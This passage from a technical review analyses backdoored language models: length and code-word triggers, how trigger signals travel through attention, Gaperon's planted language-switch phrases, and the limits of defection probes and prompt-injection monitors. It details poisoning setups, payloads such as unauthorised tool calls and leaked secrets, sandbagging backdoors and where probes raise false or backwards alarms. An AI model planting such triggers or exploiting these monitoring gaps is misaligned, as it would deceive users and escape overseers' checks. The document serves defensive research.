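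The researchers take this as confirmation that the backdoor relies on the model's native format. That is plausible, but rewriting every conversation also cut the MMLU score by 45.9% in backdoored models and 47.4% in clean ones. A model that has lost almost half its score on a general test may fail to produce the payload for many reasons. A useful comparison would be to apply the same rewriting to a backdoor triggered by an ordinary code word, such as "marigold". If the code word still worked, the lost turn markers would be a much more convincing explanation.

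### Input length as the trigger

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models with backdoors triggered by the length of the input. A threshold trigger activates the payload at or above a certain number of tokens, a band trigger only between two lengths, and an exact trigger only at one length. In the main experiments, the model sorts news articles into four topics, and the payload is the label "World". The training data consisted of 3,000 ordinary articles and 300 poisoned ones, which already had the required length and were labeled "World" regardless of topic.

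All three types of trigger worked in all four models tested, which had about four to seven billion weights. A clean model chose "World" about 25% of the time. When triggered, two of the backdoored models chose it 100% of the time for every trigger type. For Gemma-3-4B, which Wen and colleagues later analysed, the lowest reported rate was 96.88%, for the exact trigger. Its accuracy on other inputs hardly changed.

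With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91.43%, though it varied considerably between runs (±8.49 points). Wen and colleagues also found success rates close to 100% in Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

When the training set also included 100 contradictory examples, which met the length condition but had their correct labels, the threshold trigger still succeeded 94.90% of the time. The success rate fell to 86.71% for the band trigger and 78.12% for the exact trigger. Most of the exact trigger's rates are multiples of 1/32, so that test may have used as few as 32 inputs, in which case one extra failure would lower the rate by about three percentage points.

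Length also worked when combined with a code word in a two-part trigger. The training data included normal answers to inputs that had only the word or only the length. The model still partly ignored the length and began to respond to the word in shorter inputs, because the word was much easier to detect. Adding more examples just below the length threshold corrected this.

### A blurred boundary

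None of the length triggers switched on at exactly the intended length. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to repeat its system prompt when the input reached 64 tokens. The model did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 95% at 66, and reached 100% at 67.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to rotary encoding, which gives neighbouring positions very similar angles. Counting can also be imprecise in models with no backdoor. In the line-breaking study, probes trained after layer 1 to read the character count were typically off by about five characters. Adding normal examples near the threshold sharpened the boundary in the length-triggered model but lowered the highest success rate.

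The blurred threshold affects how researchers should score a tool. Under the intended rule, the model should answer normally at 63 tokens, but it produced the payload more than half the time. A tool that attributes the payload to length on such an input is right about the model, even though the input does not meet the planted condition. Averaging the false trigger rate over all short inputs would hide the high rate near the threshold, so researchers need to report the rate at each length in that range.

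### What the model measures

The causal analysis covers one model, Gemma-3-4B, with a length threshold of only 90 tokens. It first used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to a prediction. For a comparison backdoor triggered by a code word, most of the contribution came from that word. For the length backdoor, it came from the text around and after the point where the threshold was crossed, and no single word dominated.

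This fits a length trigger, but it also shows why such a tool's output is easy to misread. The highlighted words are there only because the text was long enough, and other words in the same positions should trigger the backdoor equally well. Wen and colleagues treat the result as a correlation and use it to motivate interventions.

The next tests changed the position numbers that the model uses for rotary encoding and left the text alone. If *R* is the rotation, the score between a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* is

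$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}\,k$$

Adding the same number to every position leaves the distance between two tokens, *n* − *m*, unchanged. Multiplying every position by a factor *s* changes the distance to *s*(*n* − *m*), so the tokens appear further apart even though none were added. A later test added dummy tokens that the model's attention was set to ignore. The table gives the results of all these tests.

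| Real tokens | Change to the input | Share labelled "World" |
|---|---|---|
| 30–60 | None | 24.2% |
| 30–60 | All positions shifted by 40 or 80 | 24.2% |
| 30–60 | All positions doubled | 81.7% |
| 30–60 | All positions tripled | 100% |
| 95 or more | None | 100% |
| 50 | None | 26.7% |
| 50 | 50 ignored tokens added before or after | 26.7% |
| 100 | None (a different article) | 100% |

The stretching result is the most informative because the payload appears in short articles, which lack the wording typical of long ones, when their tokens seem further apart. The result is also evidence against the simple head described earlier, which spreads its attention equally over all tokens. Stretching does not change the number of tokens, so a head that measured only 1/*L* would be unaffected.

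A threshold on total span roughly fits the size of the effect. Doubling the positions moves the last token past position 89 only if the article has at least 46 tokens. If article lengths were spread evenly between 30 and 60 tokens, about half would cross the threshold. Including articles that would be labelled "World" anyway, this predicts a rate of about 61%. The measured rate is higher, at 81.7%, perhaps because the threshold is not sharp or because the model also responds to the wider gaps between neighbouring tokens.

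Those wider gaps also weaken the test. Neighbouring words in normal text are never two or three positions apart, and a model might default to one label on such unfamiliar input. Wen and colleagues ran the intervention only on the backdoored model. Stretching the same articles for a clean model would show whether it also starts to answer "World". If halving the positions in a 100-token article stopped the payload, that would show that the backdoor requires the long span and doesn't merely respond to it.

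The shifting and padding tests provide less evidence about the backdoor than they seem to. With rotary encoding, the equation above already implies that a uniform shift changes nothing. Padding tokens that attention ignores cannot influence the other tokens, and putting them first can at most shift every position by the same amount. The tests confirm that the software behaves as expected and rule out that the model uses the total size of the padded input. They couldn't have supported any other explanation of how the backdoor works.

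Wen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65, using the residual stream at the last token and 100 inputs of each kind. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random long input higher than a random short one (0.5 is chance). In the clean model, the probes easily distinguished long inputs from short ones in the early layers, but the AUC fell to 0.90 by layer 34. In the backdoored model, it was 1.0 at every layer.

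Wen and colleagues conclude that the backdoor training preserved the length signal through to the output. As with the refusal direction, though, the signal in the late layers may partly reflect the model's upcoming answer, because the backdoored model labels long inputs "World". The label alone would not quite explain the result, since it would give an AUC of about 0.88 if all the long inputs and about 24% of the short ones received it. The remaining information could be length or something else that accompanies the payload, such as the model's confidence.

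The clean model's AUC of 0.90 is high for a model that has no reason to use length in its answer, so a probe's ability to read input length is not evidence of a backdoor. Only the difference between the two models is informative. Researchers could test whether the backdoor uses the length signal by replacing it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. If they gave a 100-token input the length signal of a 50-token one and the payload disappeared, they would have located a cause inside the model.

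### From 90 tokens to thousands

Wen and colleagues also tested conversations in which the payload, an unauthorised tool call, should appear once the accumulated text was long enough. It appeared in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 78.1% from 700 upwards. Length triggers can therefore work over several hundred tokens, although less reliably. The experiment did not separate the effect of token count from that of turn count, and the causal analysis did not cover it.

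The 90-token results may not carry over to longer inputs. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), five of every six layers in this model family attend only to a window of 1,024 tokens, while the remaining global layers attend to the whole context. Every layer can therefore access all of a 90-token input, but at 3,000 tokens most cannot, so the length signal has to pass through the few global layers or travel in stages. The two kinds of layer also use different rotary frequencies.

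To repeat the analysis with a threshold of 3,000 tokens, researchers would first have to measure both rates at many lengths around that threshold. In the 64-token experiment, the rate rose from 15% to 100% over seven tokens, or about 11% of the threshold. Nobody knows whether the width of this transition grows in proportion to the threshold, but if it does, the transition at 3,000 tokens would cover more than 300 tokens.

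Researchers would then have to stretch the positions of inputs of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, do the same in a clean model, and compress the positions of inputs above the threshold. Stretching only the global layers or only the local ones would help show which of them measure length. The padding test would be more useful if the padding were neutral text that the model can attend to, so that the real length changes while the article stays the same. For the probe, researchers would need long and short inputs that receive the same label, with lengths closer to the threshold than 65 and 90. For conversations, they would also have to keep the number of turns fixed while varying the length, as in the DeepSeek control.

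Newer models may need a different version of the stretching test. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes global layers with only partial rotary encoding. The model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses no rotary encoding in its global layers, which rely on position information from the local layers around them, so changing the position numbers would affect them only indirectly. If stretching failed to activate a length backdoor in such a model, the model might still be measuring length by the number of tokens it can attend to.

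## How the trigger's signal reaches the output

Unlike a length trigger, a code word has a specific position in the text, so researchers can ask how its signal crosses the 3,000 tokens between "marigold" and the library sentence. The signal could take three routes, and a model may use more than one.

### Three possible routes

On the direct route, the answer's tokens attend to the code word "marigold" itself. At the position just before the closing sentence, an attention head attends to the code word and adds the word's signal to the residual stream.

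On the relay route, tokens between the trigger and the output carry the signal. For example, the last token of the system prompt might attend to the code word "marigold" and store the fact that the condition holds. The answer tokens could then attend to that token instead of the code word.

In the third route, the trigger changes an early part of the reply, and that text then causes the later behavior. The agents that Syros and colleagues trained may work this way, since they comment on the keyword before they act. A trigger word that the model itself wrote in an earlier reply has a similar effect.

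To tell the first two routes apart, researchers need to change attention or activations. Changing the text between trigger and payload won't work, because if they swap the pasted document for another of the same length, the new tokens may relay the signal just as well. The table shows the results expected from each route operating alone. In every row but the last, the reply's text stays fixed up to the closing sentence.

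| Change | Direct route | Relay route | Early reply as new cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "marigold" with "daffodil" | Payload stops | Payload stops | Payload continues |
| Stop the answer's tokens from attending to "marigold" | Payload stops | Payload continues | Payload continues |
| Give the tokens in between the activations from a "daffodil" run | Payload continues | Payload stops | Payload continues |
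| Replace the early part of the reply with neutral text | Payload continues | Payload continues | Payload stops |

Keeping the reply unchanged matters most in the first row, because if the model wrote a new reply without the code word, the early remark would not appear and the payload would stop on all three routes.

The trigger's signal is harder to trace when it takes both the direct and relay routes. Suppose each route contributes 4 units of signal. If the payload needs 3 units, blocking either route alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. If it needs 5, blocking either one stops the payload, so each seems to be the only route. Researchers therefore have to block the routes both separately and together.

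### The arithmetic of direct attention

Suppose a head gives the code word a score *s* points higher than each of *n* equal competitors. The code word's attention weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Competing tokens | Weight when *s* = 7 | Score advantage needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 6.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.27 | 10.2 |
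| 100,000 | 0.011 | 13.7 |

An attention head that puts 90% of its weight on the code word among 100 tokens puts about 1% on it among 100,000, if the code word's score advantage over the other tokens stays the same. Keeping the weight at 90% takes only about twice that advantage, but learning the trigger in short contexts doesn't train the head to produce it.

A relay can ease the problem, because a token near the start of a long context has little earlier text competing for its attention. If *m* such tokens store the signal and the answer scores each of them *s* points above the rest, their combined weight is

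$$w = \frac{m e^s}{m e^s + n}$$

With *s* = 7 and 100,000 competitors, a single copy receives 1.1% of the weight, while 100 copies together receive 52%. Having 100 copies has the same effect as raising a single copy's score by ln 100, or about 4.6 points, so the copies don't have to be near the answer.

### How real models differ from this picture

Competitors' scores are never exactly equal. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, their combined weight is about 7.4 times what it would be if they all had the average score, and the code word needs 2 more points to keep its share. In the retrieval experiments described earlier, near-identical decoys did much more damage.

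However, a trigger may not need close to 90% of a head's attention. In the language-switching model that Kulumba and colleagues examined, the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time, even though the average attention weight from the last trigger token to the other trigger tokens peaked at about 0.10 to 0.12 in the layers that assemble the trigger. Many heads contributed, and a small attention weight can carry a strong signal if the value vector it multiplies is large.

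A small share of attention heads, called "retrieval heads", attend from an answer back to the distant words it copies. They show that heads can attend directly over long distances, but the library sentence does not copy "marigold", so a trained backdoor may or may not rely on them.

Architecture can also rule out the direct route in most layers. In the Gemma 3 models, local layers attend only within a window of 1,024 tokens, so a signal that has to travel 3,000 tokens needs either one global layer or at least three local layers, each passing it to a later token. Some other models multiply attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. Increasing the context from 100 to 100,000 tokens would then raise a 7-point advantage in attention score to 17.5 points, enough for an attention weight above 0.99.

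### Inside the Gaperon models

The most detailed evidence on how a trigger's signal moves through a model comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French models. Its developers planted two Latin trigger phrases during pretraining. One is the French trigger described earlier, and the other switches the output to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They took the first 20 to 100 words of 1,000 English passages and added either a real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. They copied activations from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs (activation patching) and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word of a French or German continuation.

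In the 8B model, a representation of the trigger formed at the phrase's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the model's depth, or by about the fourth of its 32 layers. In the 1B model, the German trigger's representation first appeared at a token inside the phrase and moved to the last token around layer 12. The 1B model seems to relay the signal between tokens, though only across a few of them.

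Lasnier and colleagues also asked whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary language. To find the heads used for ordinary language, they left out the trigger and compared French or German contexts with English ones. They then took the ten most influential heads from each experiment. In the 8B model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from this model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. Across all three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six heads.

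Kulumba and colleagues looked only at the French trigger in the 8B model, using 100 prompts. They replaced the trigger's token embeddings with random noise, restored one internal activation at a time, and measured how much of the model's preference for French words came back. None of the early heads that gather the trigger into its last token restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%. The feed-forward part of the last layer restored by far the most, about 62%.

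The signal was hard to recognise in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell ordinary French from ordinary English at every layer, and in these layers the probes classified triggered prompts as English. Yet corrupting the last token there still stopped the model from switching to French, so the signal must have been present.

Noise can damage a model in ways unrelated to the trigger, and in six of ten cases checked by hand, it produced garbled text. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words instead of noise. The results at layers 7, 15 and 31 hardly changed. But restoring the last token at layer 3 brought back 47% of the effect instead of 1%, so the percentages for early layers depend heavily on the method.

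Blocking attention to the trigger's tokens gives some evidence about when the model reads them. When the researchers blocked it in every layer, the switch to French disappeared. Blocking it only in the last layers had no effect. The switch weakened gradually as they extended the block back to layer 17, so the model seems to have read the information required for the switch by that layer.

In both studies, the payload starts immediately after the Latin phrase, so the trigger distance is zero. The 20 to 100 words of context come before the trigger and don't add to this distance. The model therefore assembles the trigger and predicts the first French word at the same token, the last one in the trigger. With a distant trigger, these would happen at different tokens, and at least one more attention step would have to connect them. The Gaperon experiments can't show whether that step would be direct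 or relayed.

The patching experiments also measure only the start of the payload. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make it more likely to continue in French, as on the third route.

### Do the Gaperon studies conflict?

One study finds that the trigger uses some of the same attention heads as ordinary language, while the other finds that language probes can't detect the trigger's signal. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the findings concern different layers. Both studies find that the trigger's representation forms in early layers. The probes fail in layers 17 to 26, whereas the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. The signal could stay separate through the middle layers and pass through the shared heads only near the end.

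The studies remain in some tension because Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the late effect to the last feed-forward part rather than to attention in layers 27 and 30. However, the two studies' measurements are not directly comparable. Lasnier and colleagues inserted each head's average output and scored one specific next word, while Kulumba and colleagues used each prompt's own activations and scored a set of French words against a set of English ones. A list of the top ten heads also does not show how large each head's effect is. The studies agree on layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that responded to both triggers and Kulumba and colleagues measured an average effect of 22% for attention, although the effect varied widely between prompts.

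A further experiment weakens the claim that the French trigger depends on the shared heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled those heads, the 8B and 24B models became hardly any worse at predicting French text, with or without the trigger, but they did become worse at predicting German text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models have backup routes for French because they saw so much of it in training. The one case both studies cover is the French trigger in the 8B model. In that case, the shared heads clearly respond to the trigger, but the model can apparently do without them.

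Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as lying in a separate subspace, orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that distinguishes French from English. But they found no stable direction of that kind in layers 16 to 29, so the angle has little meaning there. The probes' failure to detect the trigger is a more solid result, though it depends on which boundary each probe learned. Each was trained on only 30 pairs of sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where countless boundaries separate the two languages perfectly, and a different one might have picked up the trigger.

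*LLM Forensics*, a follow-up by the same research group, offers better evidence that the signal is separate. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. One autoencoder for layer 15, trained on data without triggers, contained a feature that made the model write French on 91% of ordinary English prompts. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the real trigger produced French only 16% of the time. The autoencoder had captured a way to switch to French but lost most of the trigger's signal. Reconstructions discard some information of every kind, so this does not prove that the trigger's signal is completely separate from that way of switching to French.

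An autoencoder trained on data with many triggers preserved the trigger's signal: when its reconstruction replaced the model's activations, the trigger still worked 82% of the time. Removing selected features cut this to 3%. After the last layer, the best French feature mostly promoted common French words, and removing the selected features no longer stopped the switch to French. These results are consistent with a signal that is at first separate from the model's representation of ordinary French and later becomes part of it.

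### Different backdoors, similar final steps

The two Gaperon triggers also involve some of the same model components. Their top-ten lists had three heads in common in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. *LLM Forensics* found features that responded to both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers it could compare in the 8B model, but none in the 1B model.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested whether such sharing extends to triggers of different kinds. They used inserted strings, writing styles and sentence structures as triggers. The payload was always compliance with a harmful request. For each trigger *t*, they averaged the change it caused in the activation *h* at layer ℓ over 50 prompts:

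$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\right]$$

They measured this change at the prompt's last token and compared the changes caused by pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. It varied much more in the early layers, where the model presumably still has to recognise each trigger.

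Similar answers could produce similar activations even without a shared mechanism, so Iwahana and colleagues ran two checks. They looked at prompts where two triggers led to clearly different answers, and the similarity stayed high. They also got the same model to comply using an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to overcome refusals without any backdoor training. The two triggers' changes to the activations were more similar to each other than to the suffix's changes. But the first check used only four prompts and the second only 16.

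In a removal experiment, the researchers added a second backdoor with a known trigger to a Llama model, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger was present. This also disabled the original backdoor, even though the removal training did not include it.

| Original trigger | Attack success rate before | After ordinary refusal training | After removing the second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
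| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| Writing style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

The comparison shows that practice in refusing harmful requests can't explain the whole effect. But the model may have learned more broadly to refuse harmful requests even when they contain or resemble something strange, and this could affect other triggers without a shared internal mechanism. Removal barely worked when the second backdoor had a different payload, an insult at the start of the answer. Iwahana and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the shared mechanism depends on the payload. The result also fits the simpler explanation, because removing an insult gives the model little practice in refusing. A more direct test would be to transfer the activation change from one trigger into a run with neither trigger and see whether the payload appears.

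If a trigger at 500 tokens and another at 3,000 share the final steps to the output, they may cause nearly the same change just before the answer. A tool that detects this change could warn of the payload without revealing which trigger caused it or where that trigger was.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a related convergence, in which a trigger makes harmful requests look much more like harmless ones inside the model. It also reports that moving the trigger within the prompt has little effect on the response, which would make sense if signals from different positions end in the same late state. However, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. If a model reacts to many inserted words, a successful test at a new position is weaker evidence of how well it finds one particular word.

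### Attention around the trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained models to reproduce the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, placing the trigger before the rest of the prompt. They then averaged attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

When the payload was a fixed hostile sentence, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while later prompt tokens gave them almost no attention. A normal attention map forms one triangle, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Here the map split into two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt. The pattern was weaker when the payload was insecure code, which has to depend on the request as well as the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger largely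 in isolation.

This fits the Gaperon result that a trigger's tokens first combine among themselves. The tokens of a compact trigger are neighbours, so that step should work equally well however far the trigger is from the answer. The two parts of a distributed trigger, such as "marigold" and "teapot", cannot combine this way.

The low average attention to the trigger from prompt tokens that could relay its signal is only weak evidence against a relay. The average is taken over 256 heads, so it would be only 0.0035 if one head gave 90% of its weight to the trigger and the others gave none. A relay could also pick up the signal in the layers before layer 12, which the average does not cover. The direct route is just as hard to judge, because the measurement covers attention from the prompt's tokens but not from the answer's.

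A blog post, also titled *Sleeper agents*, repeated the analysis on Mistral-7B and added a comparison with the original model. In the 16 most affected heads, attention from the instruction to the trigger fell to 20% of its original level. A large drop was guaranteed because the author chose the heads whose attention had fallen most. Across the 256 most affected heads, attention fell to 28%, and the 240 heads outside the top 16 lost about 70%. These figures suggest a broad change, although the author concludes that the backdoor works through a small, specific circuit. Fine-tuning in general might cause a change this broad, so a model fine-tuned on the same data without the backdoor would be a useful control.

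The attention pattern may not distinguish a working trigger from a broken one. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner for unknown triggers combines this pattern with training text that the model has memorised and two measures of the model's output. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but these results do not show how much the attention measure contributed. When the blog's author ran the scanner on the Mistral model, the three best candidates had the same attention score to three decimal places. The third lacked the trigger's opening character, and removing that character had reduced the attack success rate to zero in an earlier test. The output measures separated this candidate from the other two.

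The distances are also short. In the Mistral experiment, the instructions after the trigger were just over 20 tokens long. To learn how a signal crosses 3,000 tokens, researchers would need to measure each head's attention from the start of the answer as they move the trigger further back, then block that attention to see whether the payload depends on it.

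## What probes can read far from the trigger

Blocking attention head by head is slow, and using a probe takes much less work. A probe computes a single score from the residual stream at one position, regardless of the route the signal took to reach it. This makes probes easy to apply to long inputs but limits what we can learn from them about a distant cause.

### Building a probe from two averages

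Researchers start with two sets of examples, one with the property they want to detect and one without it. They run the model on every example, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$u = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x), \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot u$$

*P* is the set with the property, *N* is the set without it, *h*(*x*) is the recorded activation, and *s*(*x*) is the probe's score for a new input. If the average activations for *P* and *N* were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction *u* would be (2, 0), and a new activation of (4, 7) would score 8. The 7 has no effect because the two sets have the same average in that dimension. Zhang and colleagues' refusal direction is a probe of this kind. Logistic regression, another common method, also gives each dimension a weight but chooses the weights that best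 separate the examples.

The choice of token matters for a distant trigger. Tokens can't attend to later text, so a probe applied at the code word "marigold" would give the same score whether 30 or 3,000 tokens follow. That score wouldn't show whether any information about the code word reached later tokens. A probe at the last token of the prompt can detect the code word only if attention has carried some trace of it there.

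A high probe score shows that information is present at that token, but not that the model uses it. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) reports that probes could identify the position of a key fact in a long input even when the model failed to use the fact in its answer. A high score also doesn't show where the information came from, since either the trigger or a later remark about it could raise the score. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent. Kulumba and colleagues' language probes missed the Latin trigger's signal in layers where the switch to French still depended on it.

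### Anthropic's defection probes

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic post from April 2024, applied the two-averages method to the *Sleeper Agents* models. The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any bad behaviour. The smallest training set was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The probe was the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation at a middle layer, and it scored new prompts at their final token, before the model had written anything.

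AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used with the length probes, here shows how well a probe separates prompts that lead to bad behaviour from prompts that don't. The two-text probe reached 99.3%. Similar questions and a set of 50 questions written by a language model also gave scores above 99%. The same method worked for both payloads (insecure code and the hostile sentence) and across several base models, triggers and ways of planting the backdoor.

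For distant triggers, the most useful comparison is with ordinary questions. The code models misbehave only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. Non-coding questions with the year 2024 did not score high, so the probe was detecting something closer to the coming behaviour than to the year itself. The separation was absent in early layers, clearest a little before the middle of the model, and gradually weaker towards the end.

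It is less clear that the probe detected anything like an intention to do harm. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although most did poorly. The triggered coding prompts evidently differed so much from the others inside the model that many directions could separate them. The original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, showed no such separation.

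Anthropic warns that this large difference may result from how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and may not exist in a model that became deceptive in some other way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* makes this concern more plausible. However, the traces it describes appear even on unrelated text, while the defection signal depended on the trigger.

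Asking the model directly would not have worked. In replies to readers, Anthropic's researchers describe letting a code model reason in private and then asking it whether it was doing something dangerous. The relative probability it assigned to "yes" and "no" predicted its behaviour no better than chance.

### Weaker results on other backdoors

A later replication was much less successful. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built defection probes from 50 yes/no questions and tested them on six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The backdoored behaviors included harmful answers, needless refusals, a fixed sentence and wrong sentiment labels. Each test used the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger.

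Across 37 combinations of model and backdoor, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.106 to 0.849. In 11 of them it was below 0.5, so the probe tended to score clean prompts higher than triggered ones. At 0.106, it ranked about 89% of pairs of clean and triggered prompts the wrong way round. The activations clearly differed in that case, but an auditor who did not know which prompts were triggered would have read the difference backwards. The 0.106 comes from a task labelled "sandbagging", which appears to be the backdoor where a password unlocks normal answers. If so, the trigger makes the model behave better, and a probe for misbehaviour should score triggered prompts lower. In the other five models, however, the AUROC on this task was between 0.461 and 0.658.

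Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models, light fine-tuning and a wider range of payloads, some of which have little to do with danger. Producing a wrong sentiment label or the library sentence may not involve the internal state identified using questions about malice.

To improve on the defection probe, they selected the ten sparse autoencoder features that changed most in one backdoored model, trained two classifiers on those features, and applied the classifiers to other backdoors. The better classifier's AUROC averaged 0.601 to 0.807, depending on the model, compared with 0.396 to 0.672 for the defection probe. The best single feature averaged 0.697 to 0.868, but choosing the best feature for each backdoor requires knowing which prompts are triggered.

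They also tested whether the defection direction could cause the behaviour. Adding it to the activations on clean prompts produced the payload 99% to 100% of the time for three backdoors and 41% to 51% for the other three. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 1 to 44 percentage points. A direction that can produce a payload is therefore not necessarily the one the trigger acts through.

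A trigger is easier to detect when the probe has been trained on it. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that such probes, applied at the final token, needed fewer examples to recognise a trigger in text returned by the environment than in the user's query.

### When the warning appears

A backdoored model might form an "about to misbehave" state at the last token of the prompt, and this state might be the same at every trigger distance. If so, a probe for it would work at any distance at which the backdoor still worked, because the model would already have completed the difficult step of carrying the signal across the text. Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers cause similar late changes, which makes such a state plausible, at least when the payload is the same.

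But the model may not need this state so early. In the running example, the library sentence comes after the advice about eggs, so the model could write the advice normally and attend to "marigold" only when it reaches the end. A probe at the last token of the prompt would then find nothing, while a probe just before the closing sentence might work well. The code models in *Sleeper Agents* also produced their payload partway through a reply, yet the signal was present before the reply began. Their payload affects how the model writes the code, however, so an early signal is more useful than for a sentence added at the end.

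*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measures how early such a warning appears in models with no backdoor. An agent has to keep a secret, such as an access token, while another agent presses for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe reads the first agent's activations at the last token of its input before each call (a reply or tool use). The paper compares only calls from the same scenario and round, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising that leaks happen early.

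| What the probe predicts | AUROC for Qwen3-32B | AUROC for gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| This call will leak | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The next call will leak | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A leak in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A leak at some point | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The warning is strong just before the leak but weak earlier. If backdoors behave similarly, a probe would be little help in predicting a payload several turns away, even when the trigger is already in the conversation. The comparison is imperfect because an agent under pressure may not yet be committed to leaking, whereas a planted trigger can fix the outcome from the start.

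The gpt-oss-20b model reasons before it answers. On new test episodes, a probe that took the highest score over the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.82 at the last token of the input. Some of the signal may therefore form while the model writes its reasoning, although the test included only 26 leaking calls.

The experiment also shows how easily a probe can detect the situation instead of the planned behaviour. A simple text classifier trained on the same calls scored 0.93 for Qwen3-32B, close to the probe's 0.96. When Raghav changed the rules to allow sharing the secret, the probe's scores for saved calls that leaked it hardly changed. The probe was detecting an upcoming disclosure, or the circumstances that lead to one, rather than a rule violation.

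### Probes trained on short inputs

Even if the warning state forms in time, it may look different in a long context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted it on general yes/no questions, both with no preceding conversation and after a prompt telling the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction would not merely track the answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious.

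For general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, the direction kept working. For questions on the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the direction reversed, so answers that had counted as false now scored as true. The content of the context mattered more than its length. Defection probes are trained on questions about the model's own conduct, so a long conversation about that conduct would be a demanding test for them.

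A probe can also succeed in long conversations for the wrong reason. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes that detect malicious instructions in an agent's tool results. On the standard test, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers about position and text length, without the model's activations. The malicious text tended to arrive at predictable moments and make the tool result longer.

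They then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the malicious text. The standard probes raised a false alarm on a median of 80% of these clean copies, and on 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack. Adding such cases to the training data, along with other changes, lowered these rates to 17% and 11%. All these figures are for applications the probes had seen in training. A probe for a distant trigger could be misled in the same way if triggered inputs are longer than clean ones or laid out differently.

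### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every token makes many decisions on a long input. If each harmless token independently has a probability *p* of causing an alarm, the probability of at least one alarm in *n* tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 tokens, a 200-token input raises a false alarm 2% of the time, and a 100,000-token input more than 99.99% of the time. Keeping the longer input at 2% would require a rate of about one in five million tokens.

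Raghav set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. The agents that never leaked made a median of 23 calls each, so independent errors would put at least one alarm in 69% of their episodes. The measured figure was 59%, because real errors are not independent and alarms tended to cluster in the same episodes. A stricter threshold that flagged only about 5% of these episodes caught just 26% of the episodes with a leak.

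A probe at the last token of the prompt makes only one decision per reply, so this problem grows with the number of turns and not with the number of tokens. But it depends on the model bringing the signal to that token. The alternative is to score every token and pool the scores. For token scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, three common methods are

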